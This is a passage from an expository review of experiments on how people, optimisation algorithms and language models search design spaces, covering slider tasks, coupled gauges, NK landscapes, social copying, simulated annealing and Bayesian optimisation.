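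Bossek, Doerr and Kerschke (2020), in *Initial Design Strategies and their Effects on Sequential Model-Based Optimization*, varied the share of the budget spent on initial trials from 10% to 100%. Their 720 problems combined 24 mathematical test functions with two to ten settings and budgets of 16 to 512 trials. Small initial sets usually gave the best results. But on some problems, spending the entire budget on random or evenly spread trials beat every version that used the model, and the researchers found no clear pattern in which problems these were. A small number of early random trials therefore seems a reasonable default, but people can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar problem is an exception.

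### Giving the strategies to students

For the last phase, Egan and colleagues recruited 30 senior undergraduates and graduate students from a class on cellular biomechanics. The students used learn and apply on the three tasks from the first phase. On three additional tasks they used the expert version, with the sliders' real names and a table showing what each slider did. Everyone's first trial had all sliders in the middle. One group then followed the strategy directly. The other used a broad form, in which the software generated random designs for the second, third and fourth trials.

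On the first three tasks, the researchers could compare these students with the unguided students from the first phase. The broad group did better than the unguided students on all three. The direct group did better on the capped and two-limit tasks but not on the speed task, where the programs had also done badly without random trials. The simulations had therefore predicted which strategy would fail on which task, and this is probably the study's strongest evidence that they reflected real features of the tasks.

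The students averaged about 0.8 over all six tasks with either form of the strategy. The programs averaged about 0.8 with the direct form and 0.74 with the broad form. The random trials thus lowered the programs' average score but did not seem to lower the students'. Egan and colleagues suggest that the broad form may be the better choice for people, since it did well on several types of task.

Most of that difference came from three of the six tasks, on which students in the broad group did much better than the programs. The researchers think that the students could see which sliders mattered most and change those first, whereas the programs picked a slider at random and moved it a random distance. The students had only two trials left to apply what they knew, so a good choice of slider would matter a lot. But the groups were small and the errors in the human averages were large, so 0.8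 for both forms doesn't establish that people lose nothing by using random trials.

The students did clearly worse than the programs in one case, the two-limit task with the direct form. About half of them moved the detachment rate first, whereas a program choosing at random would do so a quarter of the time. That slider was at the top left of the screen, which was apparently a poor place to begin. The labels carried no information, so the screen layout influenced the students' search, as people tend to work through unlabelled options from top to bottom and left to right.

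### What else could explain the improvement

The guided students did better than the unguided ones, but the two groups differed in more than the strategy.

Egan and colleagues did not randomly assign students to guidance or no guidance; the unguided students came from an earlier class in a different course. The researchers argue that the comparison is conservative because the mechanical engineering seniors, who most resembled the unguided group, were the strongest performers in the new class. That makes a large difference in ability between the groups less likely, but random assignment would have settled the question.

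Students were randomly assigned to the direct and broad forms, but the researchers then altered the groups. Before teaching the strategies, they gave everyone a control task, and one group scored slightly higher. They removed that group's best performers, three in all, until the averages matched. If anything, removing strong students makes the advantage over the unguided class look smaller. Its effect on the comparison between direct and broad is harder to judge, because a score from one task with ten trials reflects luck as well as skill. If the two groups were equally able and one had been lucky, removing its three best students would have made it the weaker group.

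The guided students also had different software. It rejected any design that broke the strategy and gave the reason. It marked each slider's position in the best design so far, showed which positions the strategy allowed next, and filled in a table of what the student had learned about each slider. The unguided students could see the earlier results on the screen but had none of these aids. Any of the aids might have helped without the strategy. Measuring how much would have required another group that had the aids but was free to choose its own moves.

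The refusals are probably the most important difference. The programs chose at random among the moves their rule allowed, so a student who understood nothing and clicked on any permitted position would have scored about as well. Similar scores for students and programs are therefore weak evidence that the students learned a strategy, and no evidence that students would follow the same advice if the software let them ignore it. The broad form raises a similar doubt because the software chose the random designs. People choosing for themselves might not use three of ten trials on designs they have no reason to think are good.

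The results may also depend on the tasks. Egan and colleagues picked the strategies by running programs on six tasks, then gave the students the same six tasks. They say that a different task or number of trials could favour a different strategy, with more random trials as the number of settings grows, and they expect their method to carry over better than the specific rules it produced. The space was also small and orderly, with 625 designs, and the same settings always gave the same result. With noisy results, a single test of each slider would often point in the wrong direction.

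The simulations give good evidence that the learn and apply strategy suits tasks like these, because the programs differed only in their rules and ran thousands of times. The evidence that teaching people the strategy improves their search is much weaker.

### Follow-up studies

There seems to be no independent replication. Egan, Cagan and colleagues (2014) reported the same three steps in a conference paper, *Cognitive-based search strategies for complex bionanotechnology design*, including the finding that early random search helped on one of three tasks, but that paper was an early version of the same work.

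*Improving human understanding and design of complex multi-level systems* (Egan, Schunn and colleagues, 2015) describes another experiment by the same team with four sliders and ten trials. In it, 31 engineering students solved three tasks, had short lessons on how the myosins worked, and then solved three more. Fifteen students learned from charts of how each slider affected the outputs, and 16 from an animation of myosins pulling a filament. Both groups improved by about the same amount, and most on the harder tasks. The researchers found no change in how often the students changed one slider at a time or how close they stayed to their best design. The students apparently searched as before but made better-informed moves, which agrees with the simulations.

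After the lessons, about a third of the animation group could also explain an important interaction. The filament moves only while at least one myosin is attached to it, so adding myosins raises the average speed of a filament that keeps stopping but not of one that already moves continuously. Someone following learn and apply who tested the slider for the number of myosins on a continuously moving filament would note that it has no effect, which would be wrong for other designs. The students who could explain the interaction scored significantly higher on the last task than the rest of their group. There were only about five of them, and they may have been more attentive, although the two sets of students had scored about the same before the lessons. The experiment also had no group that skipped the lessons.

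A larger experiment, on a different kind of problem, tested whether people can adopt a machine's strategy when nothing forces them to. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 people to make ten moves through a network in which each link gained or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid such losses, much as a local searcher avoids a change that lowers the score.

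Brinkmann and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were programs that had trained on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, practiced by copying that player's moves, and then solved new networks on their own.

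Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with programs. In nine of these, at least one person in every later generation still used it after the programs had gone. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each of those later generations could also describe it in writing.

This is much better evidence than the slider study that people can learn a search strategy from a machine, because the assignment was random, every network was new and the players were free to ignore what they had seen. However, the conditions were favourable, since the machine's strategy earned far more than the usual one and the players could see that from the scores. Learn and apply is closer to what many of the students already did, and its advantage on a single task of ten trials is small enough that chance can hide it. People might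 therefore be slower to adopt it without software that requires it.

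## Other laboratory experiments on how people search

The slider study showed that students who stayed near their best design usually did better, but it did not explain why people search this way or what makes them stop. Experiments with other sliders, tiles and maps give partial answers. People have trouble keeping track of effects when each change has several, and they base the size of each move on the previous result. They also tend to stop looking for small improvements too soon, contrary to their reputation for searching timidly.

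### Keeping track of several effects

Frey and Hirschi (2002), in *The Effects of Coupling on Parameter Design*, paid 12 people to solve tasks with two to five sliders and an equal number of gauges. Participants had to bring every gauge into a target range covering 5% of its scale. The gauges moved only when the participant pressed a button, to mimic design work, where people usually have to run a test to see a change's effect. Participants could not use pen and paper.

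In the uncoupled tasks, each slider moved one gauge. In the coupled tasks, every slider moved several gauges, often by similar amounts, so correcting one gauge disturbed the others. A slider's effect on any one gauge stayed the same wherever the other sliders were, which means coupling is not quite the same as an interaction.

On the uncoupled tasks, people set one slider and went on to the next, and their time rose linearly with the number of sliders. Two coupled sliders were only a little harder, taking 40 seconds on average compared with 24 for two uncoupled sliders. People still moved one slider at a time, and once they had tried each one, they headed fairly directly for the target.

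People searched differently with three coupled sliders. In one typical record, almost half the moves led away from the target. Some people adjusted two sliders until two gauges were right while the others were still far off, then made a large move with the remaining sliders and started again. Each extra slider multiplied the time by about 3.4, so five sliders took roughly 39 times as long as two. In a pilot study with six sliders, many people became frustrated and would not finish.

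Frey and Hirschi explain this by the limits of short-term memory, which the psychologist George Miller put at seven items, plus or minus two. With two coupled sliders, people have four effects to remember, one for each pairing of a slider with a gauge. With three sliders there are nine, and with five there are 25. On this account, people could learn four effects and plan with them, but with nine or more they resorted to trying a move and checking whether it helped, which requires remembering only the previous result. Those who concentrated on two sliders may have been reducing the problem to a size they could remember.

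The mathematics of the tasks supports this account. Frey and Hirschi used orthonormal matrices for the coupled effects, which means that the squared errors on the gauges add up to the same total as the squared distances of the sliders from their correct positions:

|Ax − t|² = |x − x*|²

Here x is the list of slider positions, A the matrix of effects, t the targets and x* the solution. Each slider therefore contributes separately to the total error. Someone who could see that total could have set the sliders one at a time, as in an uncoupled task, without getting stuck at a local optimum. But people saw only the separate gauges and would have had to square and add the errors in their heads, so the coupled tasks were difficult because they were hard to keep track of, not because they were rugged.

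People still did far better than random guessing. Each target covered a twentieth of its gauge, so guessing over the whole scale would take about 20 times as many attempts for each added gauge. The experiment had only 12 participants, so the exact figure of 3.4 is less certain than the steep growth. Frey and Hirschi had no good explanation for why the same formula fitted the two-slider tasks, where people behaved differently, and suspected a coincidence.

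Completion time grew similarly when people later did the same kind of task in pairs. Avşar and Grogan, in *Identification of Design Strategies and Their Effects on Performance Outcomes*, analysed 192 coupled tasks attempted by 24 pairs. Each partner controlled some of the sliders and saw some of the gauges, and the two could talk. The median time was 47 seconds with two sliders, 161 with three and 492 with four, so each added slider multiplied the median time by 3 to 3.5.

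### Noticing that something is wrong

*Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models* (Savoie and Frey, 2012) found that one-change search also helps people notice when the results themselves are wrong.

Savoie and Frey recruited 54 engineers, with a median of 12 years' experience, from Draper Laboratory, an American engineering company. Each engineer used a computer simulation of a small catapult to try to land a ball as close as possible to a target 2.44 metres away. The catapult had seven settings with two values each, including the launch angle, the number of rubber bands and the metal of the throwing arm. Savoie and Frey planted a mistake in the simulation by swapping the masses of the aluminium and magnesium arms. They did not mention the mistake to the engineers, and told them only to treat the program as if a colleague had sent it and they were running it for the first time.

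Half the engineers, chosen at random, followed the adaptive one-factor-at-a-time plan, and the other half ran a balanced array of eight trials. Afterwards, Savoie and Frey asked the engineers whether the results had seemed reasonable and, if not, which setting was to blame. Fourteen of the 27 engineers who had changed one setting at a time correctly blamed the arm, compared with one of the 27 who had used the array. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 10,000 experiments.

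The likely reason is how people form expectations. The engineers had to predict each result after the first, and they usually did so by adjusting an earlier one. An engineer who has only made the arm heavier, and knows that a heavier arm throws less far, can see immediately that something is wrong if the ball goes further. In the array, any two trials differ in four of the seven settings, so the engineer has to add up four effects to predict even whether the ball will go further. This requires knowing the sizes of the effects as well as their directions, unless all four are in the same direction.

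Video recordings support the same explanation. Two raters judged whether each engineer looked surprised by each result. Engineers who changed one setting at a time looked surprised at 22 of the 26 results in which the mistake had distorted their comparison, but at 52 of the other 131. Engineers using the array looked surprised about equally often in both cases, at 22 of 46 and 43 of 102.

Knowledge of physics also helped, but less than the choice of plan. Savoie and Frey estimated that an engineer using the array would have needed a physics knowledge score more than two standard deviations above average to make up the difference.

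At the end, the engineers using the array also saw the calculated average effect of every setting. The arm had the third-largest effect of the seven, and the calculation gave it the wrong sign. Savoie and Frey suggest that those who missed the error may have forgotten what they expected by then, been too tired to notice, or trusted the statistical method too much to challenge it. Tiredness might matter less in a real project that lasts for weeks. The experiment was also limited to one simulation, one mistake and one company. Savoie and Frey recommend supplementing complex plans with a few comparisons simple enough for the engineer to know in advance what should happen.

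### How results widen or narrow the search

In *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014) had people search NK landscapes with different amounts of interaction and tracked how each result affected the next move. People searched close to their current design after a success and gradually moved further away after failures. The amount of interaction affected their behaviour only through the successes and failures it produced.

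Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and Amidi's *Cognitive microfoundations of search* used a game with ten tiles, each with two positions, which gives 1,024 possible designs. Participants changed 2.65 tiles per trial on average. A design chosen at random would differ from the previous one in about five tiles, so participants searched more locally than chance, but much less locally than if they had changed one tile at a time.

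Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher also found that people explored too much. Participants stopped looking for local improvements when more small changes would have served them better.

Suppose, for example, that three of the ten possible single changes would improve the current design. Someone who tries three different changes at random has a 29% chance of seeing all three fail (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8). If those failures lead them to search elsewhere, they abandon a design they could still have improved. The better a design is, the fewer changes improve it, so a searcher with a good design is more likely to see a run of failures.

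This is hard to reconcile with the belief that people search too locally. In Egan and colleagues' study, too, the least successful students strayed furthest from their best design. Staying close is not always right, as the speed task in the slider study showed, but *Search on Rugged Landscapes* suggests that advice to explore more could make many people's searches worse.

Avşar and Grogan's results for pairs are consistent with these findings, with a complication. Each move changed one slider, so the pairs differed in how far they moved it, how often they switched sliders and how they timed their moves. They combined nine such measures into three patterns and compared these with the time each task took, adjusting for the number of sliders and for practice. Pairs who made large and uneven moves took longer, by about 26% for each extra point they scored on that pattern. Pairs who often changed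 sliders and which partner was moving were faster, by about 12% per point. Uneven timing made no clear difference.

Avşar and Grogan recommend small changes because people learn more easily what a small change does. They may be right, but if failure makes people search more widely, some pairs may have made larger moves because they were already stuck. An experiment that limited move size for only some pairs could separate the two explanations. It is easier to see why switching between sliders helps. When every slider affects every gauge, there is little point in setting one slider perfectly before touching the next.

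Billinger, Srikanth and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and exploitation in complex search tasks*, separately examined how people decide whether to keep searching and how far to move. Early results had a lasting effect on what people thought they could achieve, and people who began well kept experimenting for longer. More recent results influenced how far people moved, especially late in the search.

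Simon's proposal that early success raises people's aspirations could explain why a good start prolongs a search, even though it brings them closer to a result they would have accepted. The risk is that someone with a few poor early trials will conclude that the space has little to offer and stop too soon. Egan and colleagues could not have seen early results affect the length of a search, because all their students used all ten trials.

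### Spaces with a structure people can learn

The contributions in an NK landscape are random, so there is little for people to understand. Many real problems have patterns that a searcher can discover and use to choose a large move instead of jumping blindly. In *Searching far away from the lamp-post*, Vuculescu (2017) tested this with a landscape built on a regular pattern. As people gathered information, they began to make moves based on a model of the problem, in addition to small steps and random jumps.

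Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and Amidi used the same game to study which people search in which way. A player has 25 attempts to set eight tiles, each with two positions, so there are 256 possible designs. Scores run from 18 to 42, and players know the maximum in advance. The scoring function, called hierarchical exclusive-or, gives points when a pair of tiles is in opposite positions, when two neighbouring pairs are mirror opposites, and so on up to the whole row.

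Changing one tile at a time works only at first in this game. One flip fixes any pair that doesn't match the pattern, but once all four pairs match, flipping any one tile breaks a pair and lowers the score. The 16 designs with four matching pairs are therefore all local optima, and only two of them have the top score. To get from one of the other 14 to the top, a player has to flip both tiles of a pair together, which keeps the pair matching.

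The researchers counted a move as local if it changed one tile of the player's best or latest design. They counted it as directed if it changed two tiles in a way that respected the pattern, and as an undirected jump otherwise. Of 7,223 moves, 53% were local, 18% directed and 29% undirected. At most 6% of random picks would have counted as local. The count of directed moves is less reliable, because a player can make one by luck, and a thoughtful move based on a wrong theory counts as an undirected jump.

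*Microfoundations of Adaptive Search in Complex Tasks* (Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and Amidi, 2023) covers three laboratory studies with 335 people. It reports that creativity, attention to detail and executive functions (the abilities people use to plan and to monitor their actions) help to explain how persistently and how far people search. The figures here come from an earlier manuscript of the same work, *Cognitive microfoundations of search*, which covers 375 people.

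In that manuscript, people who described themselves as creative made more undirected jumps and fewer local moves, both online and in the laboratory. Another 39 people took standard psychological tests at least five days after playing. Those with stronger executive functions made more local moves and fewer undirected jumps. Those who were better at learning and remembering a list of words made more directed moves, as one would expect if such moves depend on learning the pattern.

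Working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, was not related to any kind of move. That seems to conflict with Frey and Hirschi's account, but this game showed players their recent attempts, while people in the gauge tasks saw only the current state and could not take notes. Memory may limit a search mainly when people can't look up what they have already tried, which would be easy to fix.

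Poor results predicted undirected jumps much more strongly than any tested ability did, which agrees with the NK experiment. Executive functions predicted local moves better than results did. So a bad run seems to make most people jump around, while some people work through small changes more steadily than others.

These findings on ability are tentative. The researchers compared seven test scores with three kinds of move in 39 people, and about one of those 21 comparisons would look significant by chance. Six were significant, but two of these involved an overall score that included the others. They also analysed only how people moved, not how well they finished. In a game with 14 inferior local optima, a patient local searcher could easily get stuck on one.

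### Seeing other people's results

Designers can often see what others have tried, and copying a good result takes less effort than finding one. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a desert map for hidden oil over 15 rounds. Each player could see where three others had searched and how much they had found, and earned money only for their own points.

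Groups that shared information did better on average than people who searched independently, because good finds spread. Mason and Watts also varied whose finds each player could see. Earlier research had suggested that slow networks, in which information takes many steps to reach everyone, can do better on problems that need a lot of exploration, because people don't all copy the first good find. Mason and Watts found that fast networks did better, even on a landscape that should have favoured slow ones.

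In *Human Collective Intelligence under Dual Exploration-Exploitation Dilemmas*, 54 people chose among options alone for 100 rounds, and 140 did so in groups of five. Each choice earned between one and six points. People in groups averaged 397 points, while people on their own averaged 322.

Such averages can hide a drawback of copying. A player who copies a good location collects its points but learns nothing new about the map. In a talk about a similar game, Mason (2011) described this as a social dilemma, because individuals do better by copying but the group does better when they explore. In that game, decentralised networks helped the group most.

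Copying also makes people's solutions more alike. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Members of a group tended to converge on similar solutions even when an equally good alternative existed. This is a drawback for a group that wants to find every peak.

In *Social Learning Strategies in a Networked Group*, Wisdom, Song and Goldstone (2013) found that people doing another search task were selective about what they copied. Participants considered how well a solution had scored, how popular its parts were, and how similar it was to their own. When people copy solutions similar to their own, copying can be another form of local search.

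The evidence on fast and slow networks still conflicts. In an experiment built around a data science competition, *Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports that groups with slow networks found better solutions in every trial. Differences in whom people copy may explain why this conflicts with Mason and Watts' result. In simulations, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that fast networks did better when the simulated people copied the most common solution among their contacts, and slow networks did better when they copied the most successful person.

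Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, looked instead at what people share. They simulated groups of 16 on a landscape with many peaks. When members copied one another, the group's average score rose, but its best solution was worse than the best from 16 separate searchers, because the group explored less of the landscape. Mason and Watts measured average success, so their groups could have gained from sharing even if copying narrowed the search.

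Akçakır and colleagues also let the simulated members collaborate by asking others what next steps they could see from the asking member's position. Each member could see some options that others could not, so collaboration widened the search and led to a better best solution than searching separately. Slow networks did better when members mostly copied, and fast ones did better when they mostly collaborated. When members only collaborated, good solutions did not spread, and weaker members fell behind. Groups with fast networks could search widely and still spread good solutions by collaborating first and copying later.

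## Experiments comparing human designers with optimisation algorithms

An optimisation algorithm follows an explicit rule for how far to move and when to accept a worse design, so it is a useful benchmark for how people search. Researchers have compared designers with one such algorithm, used another to direct designers, and more recently given search tasks to language models.

### Simulated annealing

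Simulated annealing takes its name from the slow cooling of hot metal, which lets the atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement. It works as follows:

1. Start with any design and a high "temperature", a number that controls how readily the search accepts worse designs.
2. Pick a random design near the current one and test it.
3. If the new design is better, move to it.
4. If it is worse, move to it with a probability that depends on the temperature and on how much worse it is. Otherwise stay put.
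5. Lower the temperature a little and go back to step 2.

One formula for the probability in step 4 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/T))

where Δ is how much worse the new design is and T is the temperature. If the new design is one point worse, the probability of accepting it is about 48% at a temperature of 10, 27% at a temperature of 1, and less than 1% at 0.2.

In the three-switch example, a local search at 000 stops because changing any one switch lowers the score. Simulated annealing can accept 100, which scores one point lower, and from there the best design is one change away. By the end, the temperature is so low that the algorithm accepts almost only improvements, so it behaves like an ordinary local search. Many versions also shrink the neighbourhood in step 2 as the temperature falls, so the changes start large and end small.

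### Designing a desalination plant

In *Parameter Design Strategies*, Yu, de Weck and Yang (2015) compared this algorithm with 22 students and postdocs at MIT. The participants designed a plant that desalinates seawater by forcing it through membranes. They adjusted inputs such as the flow of incoming water and the number of pressure vessels to bring outputs such as salt content, energy use and cost within fixed limits. The five tasks had 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 inputs. Every input started at its lowest value, and a task ended when a design met all the limits. Participants could run as many trials as they had time for, and they finished an average of 4.3 of the five tasks.

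Most participants changed one input per trial, so the step size was usually the distance they moved that input, as a fraction of its range. Yu and colleagues ranked the participants by how few trials they needed, giving more weight to the harder tasks, and divided each search into five equal parts. They also counted how often a trial took someone further from the nearest design that met all the limits, and treated each such trial as accepting a worse design.

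The table shows how each measure correlated with rank. Rank 1 is the best, so a negative number means that better participants had higher values.

| Part of the search | Step size | Moves away from the target |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | −0.74 | 0.47 |
| Second fifth | −0.53 | 0.29 |
| Third fifth | −0.50 | 0.21 |
| Fourth fifth | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Last fifth | −0.29 | 0.52 |

Nearly everyone began with large steps and then took smaller ones, but the best participants took larger early steps than the rest. Over time, the faster participants almost stopped moving away from the target, while the slower ones kept doing so in about 40% of their trials. Yu and colleagues concluded that the best participants searched like a well-tuned simulated annealing algorithm.

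The resemblance to simulated annealing is fairly loose. Simulated annealing accepts worse designs most often at the start, but the better participants moved away from the target less often than the others even in the first fifth. The measure also counts every trial that went the wrong way, including those the participant undid on the next trial, which correspond to proposals that simulated annealing tests and rejects. A simpler reading is that the faster participants had learned which way to move each input and the slower ones had not. This would fit the slider study, where knowing the directions helped much more than changing one slider at a time.

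There are also reasons to doubt that large early steps caused the good results. All the inputs started at their minimum, so anyone whose target lay far away would have needed more trials to reach it with small steps. Dividing each search into fifths also affects the comparison, because the first fifth is three trials in a 15-trial search and 20 in a 100-trial search. If two people open with the same three large moves and then make smaller ones, the person who finishes sooner will have the larger average step in the first fifth. Finally, participants who knew more about desalination generally ranked higher, and they may have taken large steps because they knew where to go.

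The paper describes the slowest searches as "pseudo random" in its abstract, but reports in its results that these participants took small steps. This is hard to square with a random *search*, which picks designs from anywhere in the space and so takes large steps. A random *walk*, which moves from the current design in a random direction, can take small steps and fits the data better. Such a walk makes slow progress because many of its steps cancel out. If each step moves an input up or down at random by 5% of its range, a hundred steps typically end about half the range from the start, a distance that ten steps in one direction would cover.

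Yu and colleagues directly compared people's performance with that of simulated annealing only on the three-input task. They ran the algorithm 100 times with different neighbourhood sizes, stopping each run when it met the limits or reached 600 trials. People tended to need fewer trials than the algorithm. Both were slow when they took very small steps, and the algorithm also slowed when its average step exceeded about 0.3 of a range.

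This comparison is a weak test of human skill, because simulated annealing suits problems where it can run many trials. The algorithm had no information about desalination and did not use earlier trials to work out which direction of change improved a design. Its temperature started at 100 and fell by 10% after each trial, so for the first 22 trials it would have accepted a design one unit worse almost half the time.

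### Following a Bayesian optimiser

Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer trials. It is a form of the model-based optimisation described earlier, in which a statistical model of the results so far guides each new trial. The model predicts a score for every untried design and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. A formula called the acquisition function combines the two.

One common formula scores each design by adding a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. Suppose the model predicts 70 for design A, with an uncertainty of 2, and 60 for design B, with an uncertainty of 15. If the multiple is 1, A scores 72 and B scores 75, so the program tests B even though A has the higher prediction. If the multiple is 0.5, A scores 71 and B scores 67.5, so the program tests A. A larger multiple therefore makes the search more global.

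*Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques* (Chan, Dudley and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when an optimisation program directs a person's search. The study asked 40 novice designers to improve the speed and accuracy of a technique for touching distant objects in virtual reality, in which the virtual hand reaches further than the real one. The technique had four settings: where the extra reach begins, how strong it is, and the timing and strength of a vibration that signals contact.

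All four settings were continuous rather than discrete, so the possible designs could not be counted. To measure coverage, Chan and colleagues split each setting's range in half, which divides the space into 16 boxes, and counted how many boxes each designer reached. They repeated this with thirds, which gives 81 boxes.

Half the designers, chosen at random, searched on their own for up to an hour. They could try a design briefly or run a formal test of 36 reaches. The other half tested 40 designs that the optimiser proposed, then chose from the best.

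| Average per designer | Alone | With the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tried | 271 | 40 |
| Formal tests | 12.5 | 40 |
| Minutes spent | 52 | 78 |
| Overshoot of final designs | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Time per reach with final designs | 1.12 s | 1.19 s |

The designers who worked alone tried almost seven times as many designs as the optimiser group, but the optimiser group covered about 1.5 times as much of the design space. Some of those who worked alone said they had spent most of their time fine-tuning and knew they had left many alternatives untried. One was unhappy with the result but did not want to spend the time to start again elsewhere in the space.

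Much of the optimiser's coverage probably came from its first ten designs, which were chosen at random, without the model. Ten random designs reach between seven and eight of the 16 boxes on average.

The optimiser group's final designs were more accurate, and the difference in speed was not statistically significant. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from practice, because the designers tested their own designs. Those in the optimiser group had made 1,440 reaches in formal tests before the final measurement, compared with about 450 for the others, who also made informal ones. It is also unclear how much the model contributed, because no group tested 40 random designs.

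Designers who followed the optimiser reported less mental demand and less effort, but also much less control over the process and less ownership of the result. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their designs and confident in them. Some people in the optimiser group thought the program had broken when it proposed a design worse than the one before, although a program that deliberately tests uncertain designs will sometimes do this. Chan and colleagues suggest telling designers when the program is exploring, and letting them steer it or ask for a suggestion only when they are stuck.

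### Language models as searchers

A language model can also search a design space. Given a description of the task and the results so far, it proposes the next trial. Unlike simulated annealing, it uses general knowledge, as a person does. Several recent experiments have compared how widely language models and people explore.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) uses *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine two elements, such as water and fire, to make new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (1.3%) produce anything. Players try to find as many elements as possible, so their score is a kind of coverage. The human data came from 29,493 players, and four models from 2024 each had 500 trials per game.

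People found 42 elements on average within 500 trials. OpenAI's o1, the only model of the four that reasoned at length before answering, found 177. GPT-4o found 35, and two versions of Meta's Llama found 25 and 9. This comparison favours the models, because 90% of the people stopped before 500 trials and the average player made about 160. The game is also popular, so o1 may have learned some of its combinations in training.

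The searchers differed in how they explored as well as how much. GPT-4o and the Llama models favoured elements they had rarely used and gave little weight to how many further combinations an element might make possible. People and o1 considered both. When Pan and colleagues made the weaker models' choices more random, the models repeated themselves less, but most of their new combinations failed, because only 1.3% of combinations work. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) likewise found that in simpler tasks, with no combinations, basic models explored more randomly than people, and that letting models reason first made their exploration more deliberate.

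A group of models can explore very little if its members all search the same way. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated Mason and Watts' oil-search game with groups of 16 copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The map had 101 by 101 cells, and 7,677 of the 7,680 first guesses were the exact centre, so a group almost always learned the value of only one cell in its first round.

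Adding a sentence that told each copy to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The share of games in which a group came within a point of the maximum rose from between 25% and 54%, depending on the difficulty of the map, to between 62% and 76%. The groups still converged more tightly than people. By the last round, the average distance between two guesses was two or three cells, compared with ten in the human groups from the original experiment. (The human groups had different maps, so their payoffs are not comparable.)

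Tight convergence was not a fault in itself, though. He and colleagues also ran groups of Bayesian optimisers. These ended just as close together, but they searched more effectively before converging and came within a point of the maximum in 91% to 99% of games.

In Zhang, Huang and colleagues' *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025), people and language models built machines from standard parts in a simulator, for tasks such as throwing a boulder. The people, who were beginners, often alternated between planning, quick trials and larger redesigns. The models tended to pick a mechanism and then make small repairs to it. The procedure encouraged this, because after the first design the models were asked to edit the current machine instead of starting again. Zhang and colleagues did not test the newest models.

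People and models may explore different parts of a design space even when neither gets feedback. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same tasks of combining unrelated ideas. The 75 people scored below nearly every model, but their answers differed systematically in meaning from the models' answers, so people and models together might produce a wider range of ideas than either alone.

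Some comparisons favour language models and others favour optimisation algorithms. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with Bayesian optimisation on six discrete spaces of chemical reactions whose results chemists had already measured, with 20 trials per search. For each setting, the researchers measured how evenly a search had used the available options, on a scale from 0 (always the same one) to 1 (all equally often). Language models generally spread their trials more evenly than Bayesian optimisation did, and the better models found reactions at least as good on most of the single-goal problems.

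*Prior Knowledge or Search* (2026), by contrast, found that language models covered less of the space than any other method it tested. They moved directly to the nearest promising region, which worked when there were many good local optima and failed when the best design was isolated. Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks. Knowledge of chemistry can lead a model to try several different solvents or catalysts, but the model may have no comparable knowledge to guide it in an unfamiliar problem. The procedure also matters, since combining a language model with tree search gave the highest coverage of all.

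The most demanding example has no human comparison. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra redesign a stent, a mesh tube that doctors expand inside the body. The design had about 1,650 adjustable values, and the model could run only 15 simulations, including one of the original. In its first round, the model proposed three quite different designs. One reduced the strain in the metal by 15% but broke a limit, another increased the strain, and the third reduced it by 24%. The model refined the third design until the reduction reached 32%. The changes in the last two rounds were so small that their effect was within the noise of the simulation.

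An industrial program that makes only small changes to the surface reduced the strain by 10% and then stopped improving. When it started from a quick redesign by the language model, it reduced the strain to 20% below the original. This fits the theory that the result of a local search depends on where it starts. But Starostina and colleagues report only one full run of the finished system, so another run might have gone differently.

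### Small steps or large ones?

The slider study and the desalination study seem to support opposite strategies. Students with ten trials did better if they stayed close to their best design, while the best desalination designers took larger early steps than the other designers. Several differences between the experiments explain part of this contrast.

One difference is the number of trials. With only ten trials and four sliders whose effects are unknown, every wide jump uses a tenth of the trials. A desalination designer could make several large moves and still have time to recover.

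The two tasks also differed in starting point and scoring. Many of the slider searches began in the middle of the space, whereas every desalination search began in a corner. The slider task rewarded the best design found, so using the last few trials to improve a good design was worthwhile. The desalination task ended at the first acceptable design, so it helped to reach the right region quickly.

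Egan and colleagues also hid the meaning of the sliders, so a large move was mostly a guess. In the desalination task, the inputs had their real names, and 14 of the 22 participants had some background in the field. The stent case shows that large early moves can work even with 15 trials, if the searcher has good reasons for them.

Some of the conflict comes from how the studies measured distance. Egan and colleagues measured each move from the best design so far and averaged over the whole search, which can hide a change of approach. Yu and colleagues measured from the previous trial and looked at each phase separately. The student described in the slider study searched widely at first and more narrowly later, which resembles the pattern in the desalination searches.

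But these differences don't explain everything. If small steps help late in a search, the faster desalination designers should have taken smaller steps than the slower ones towards the end, but theirs were, if anything, still slightly larger. The least successful searchers also differed between the studies, taking large steps in the slider study and small ones in the desalination study. In the experiments on NK landscapes, failure made people search more widely, which fits the slider study but not the desalination study.

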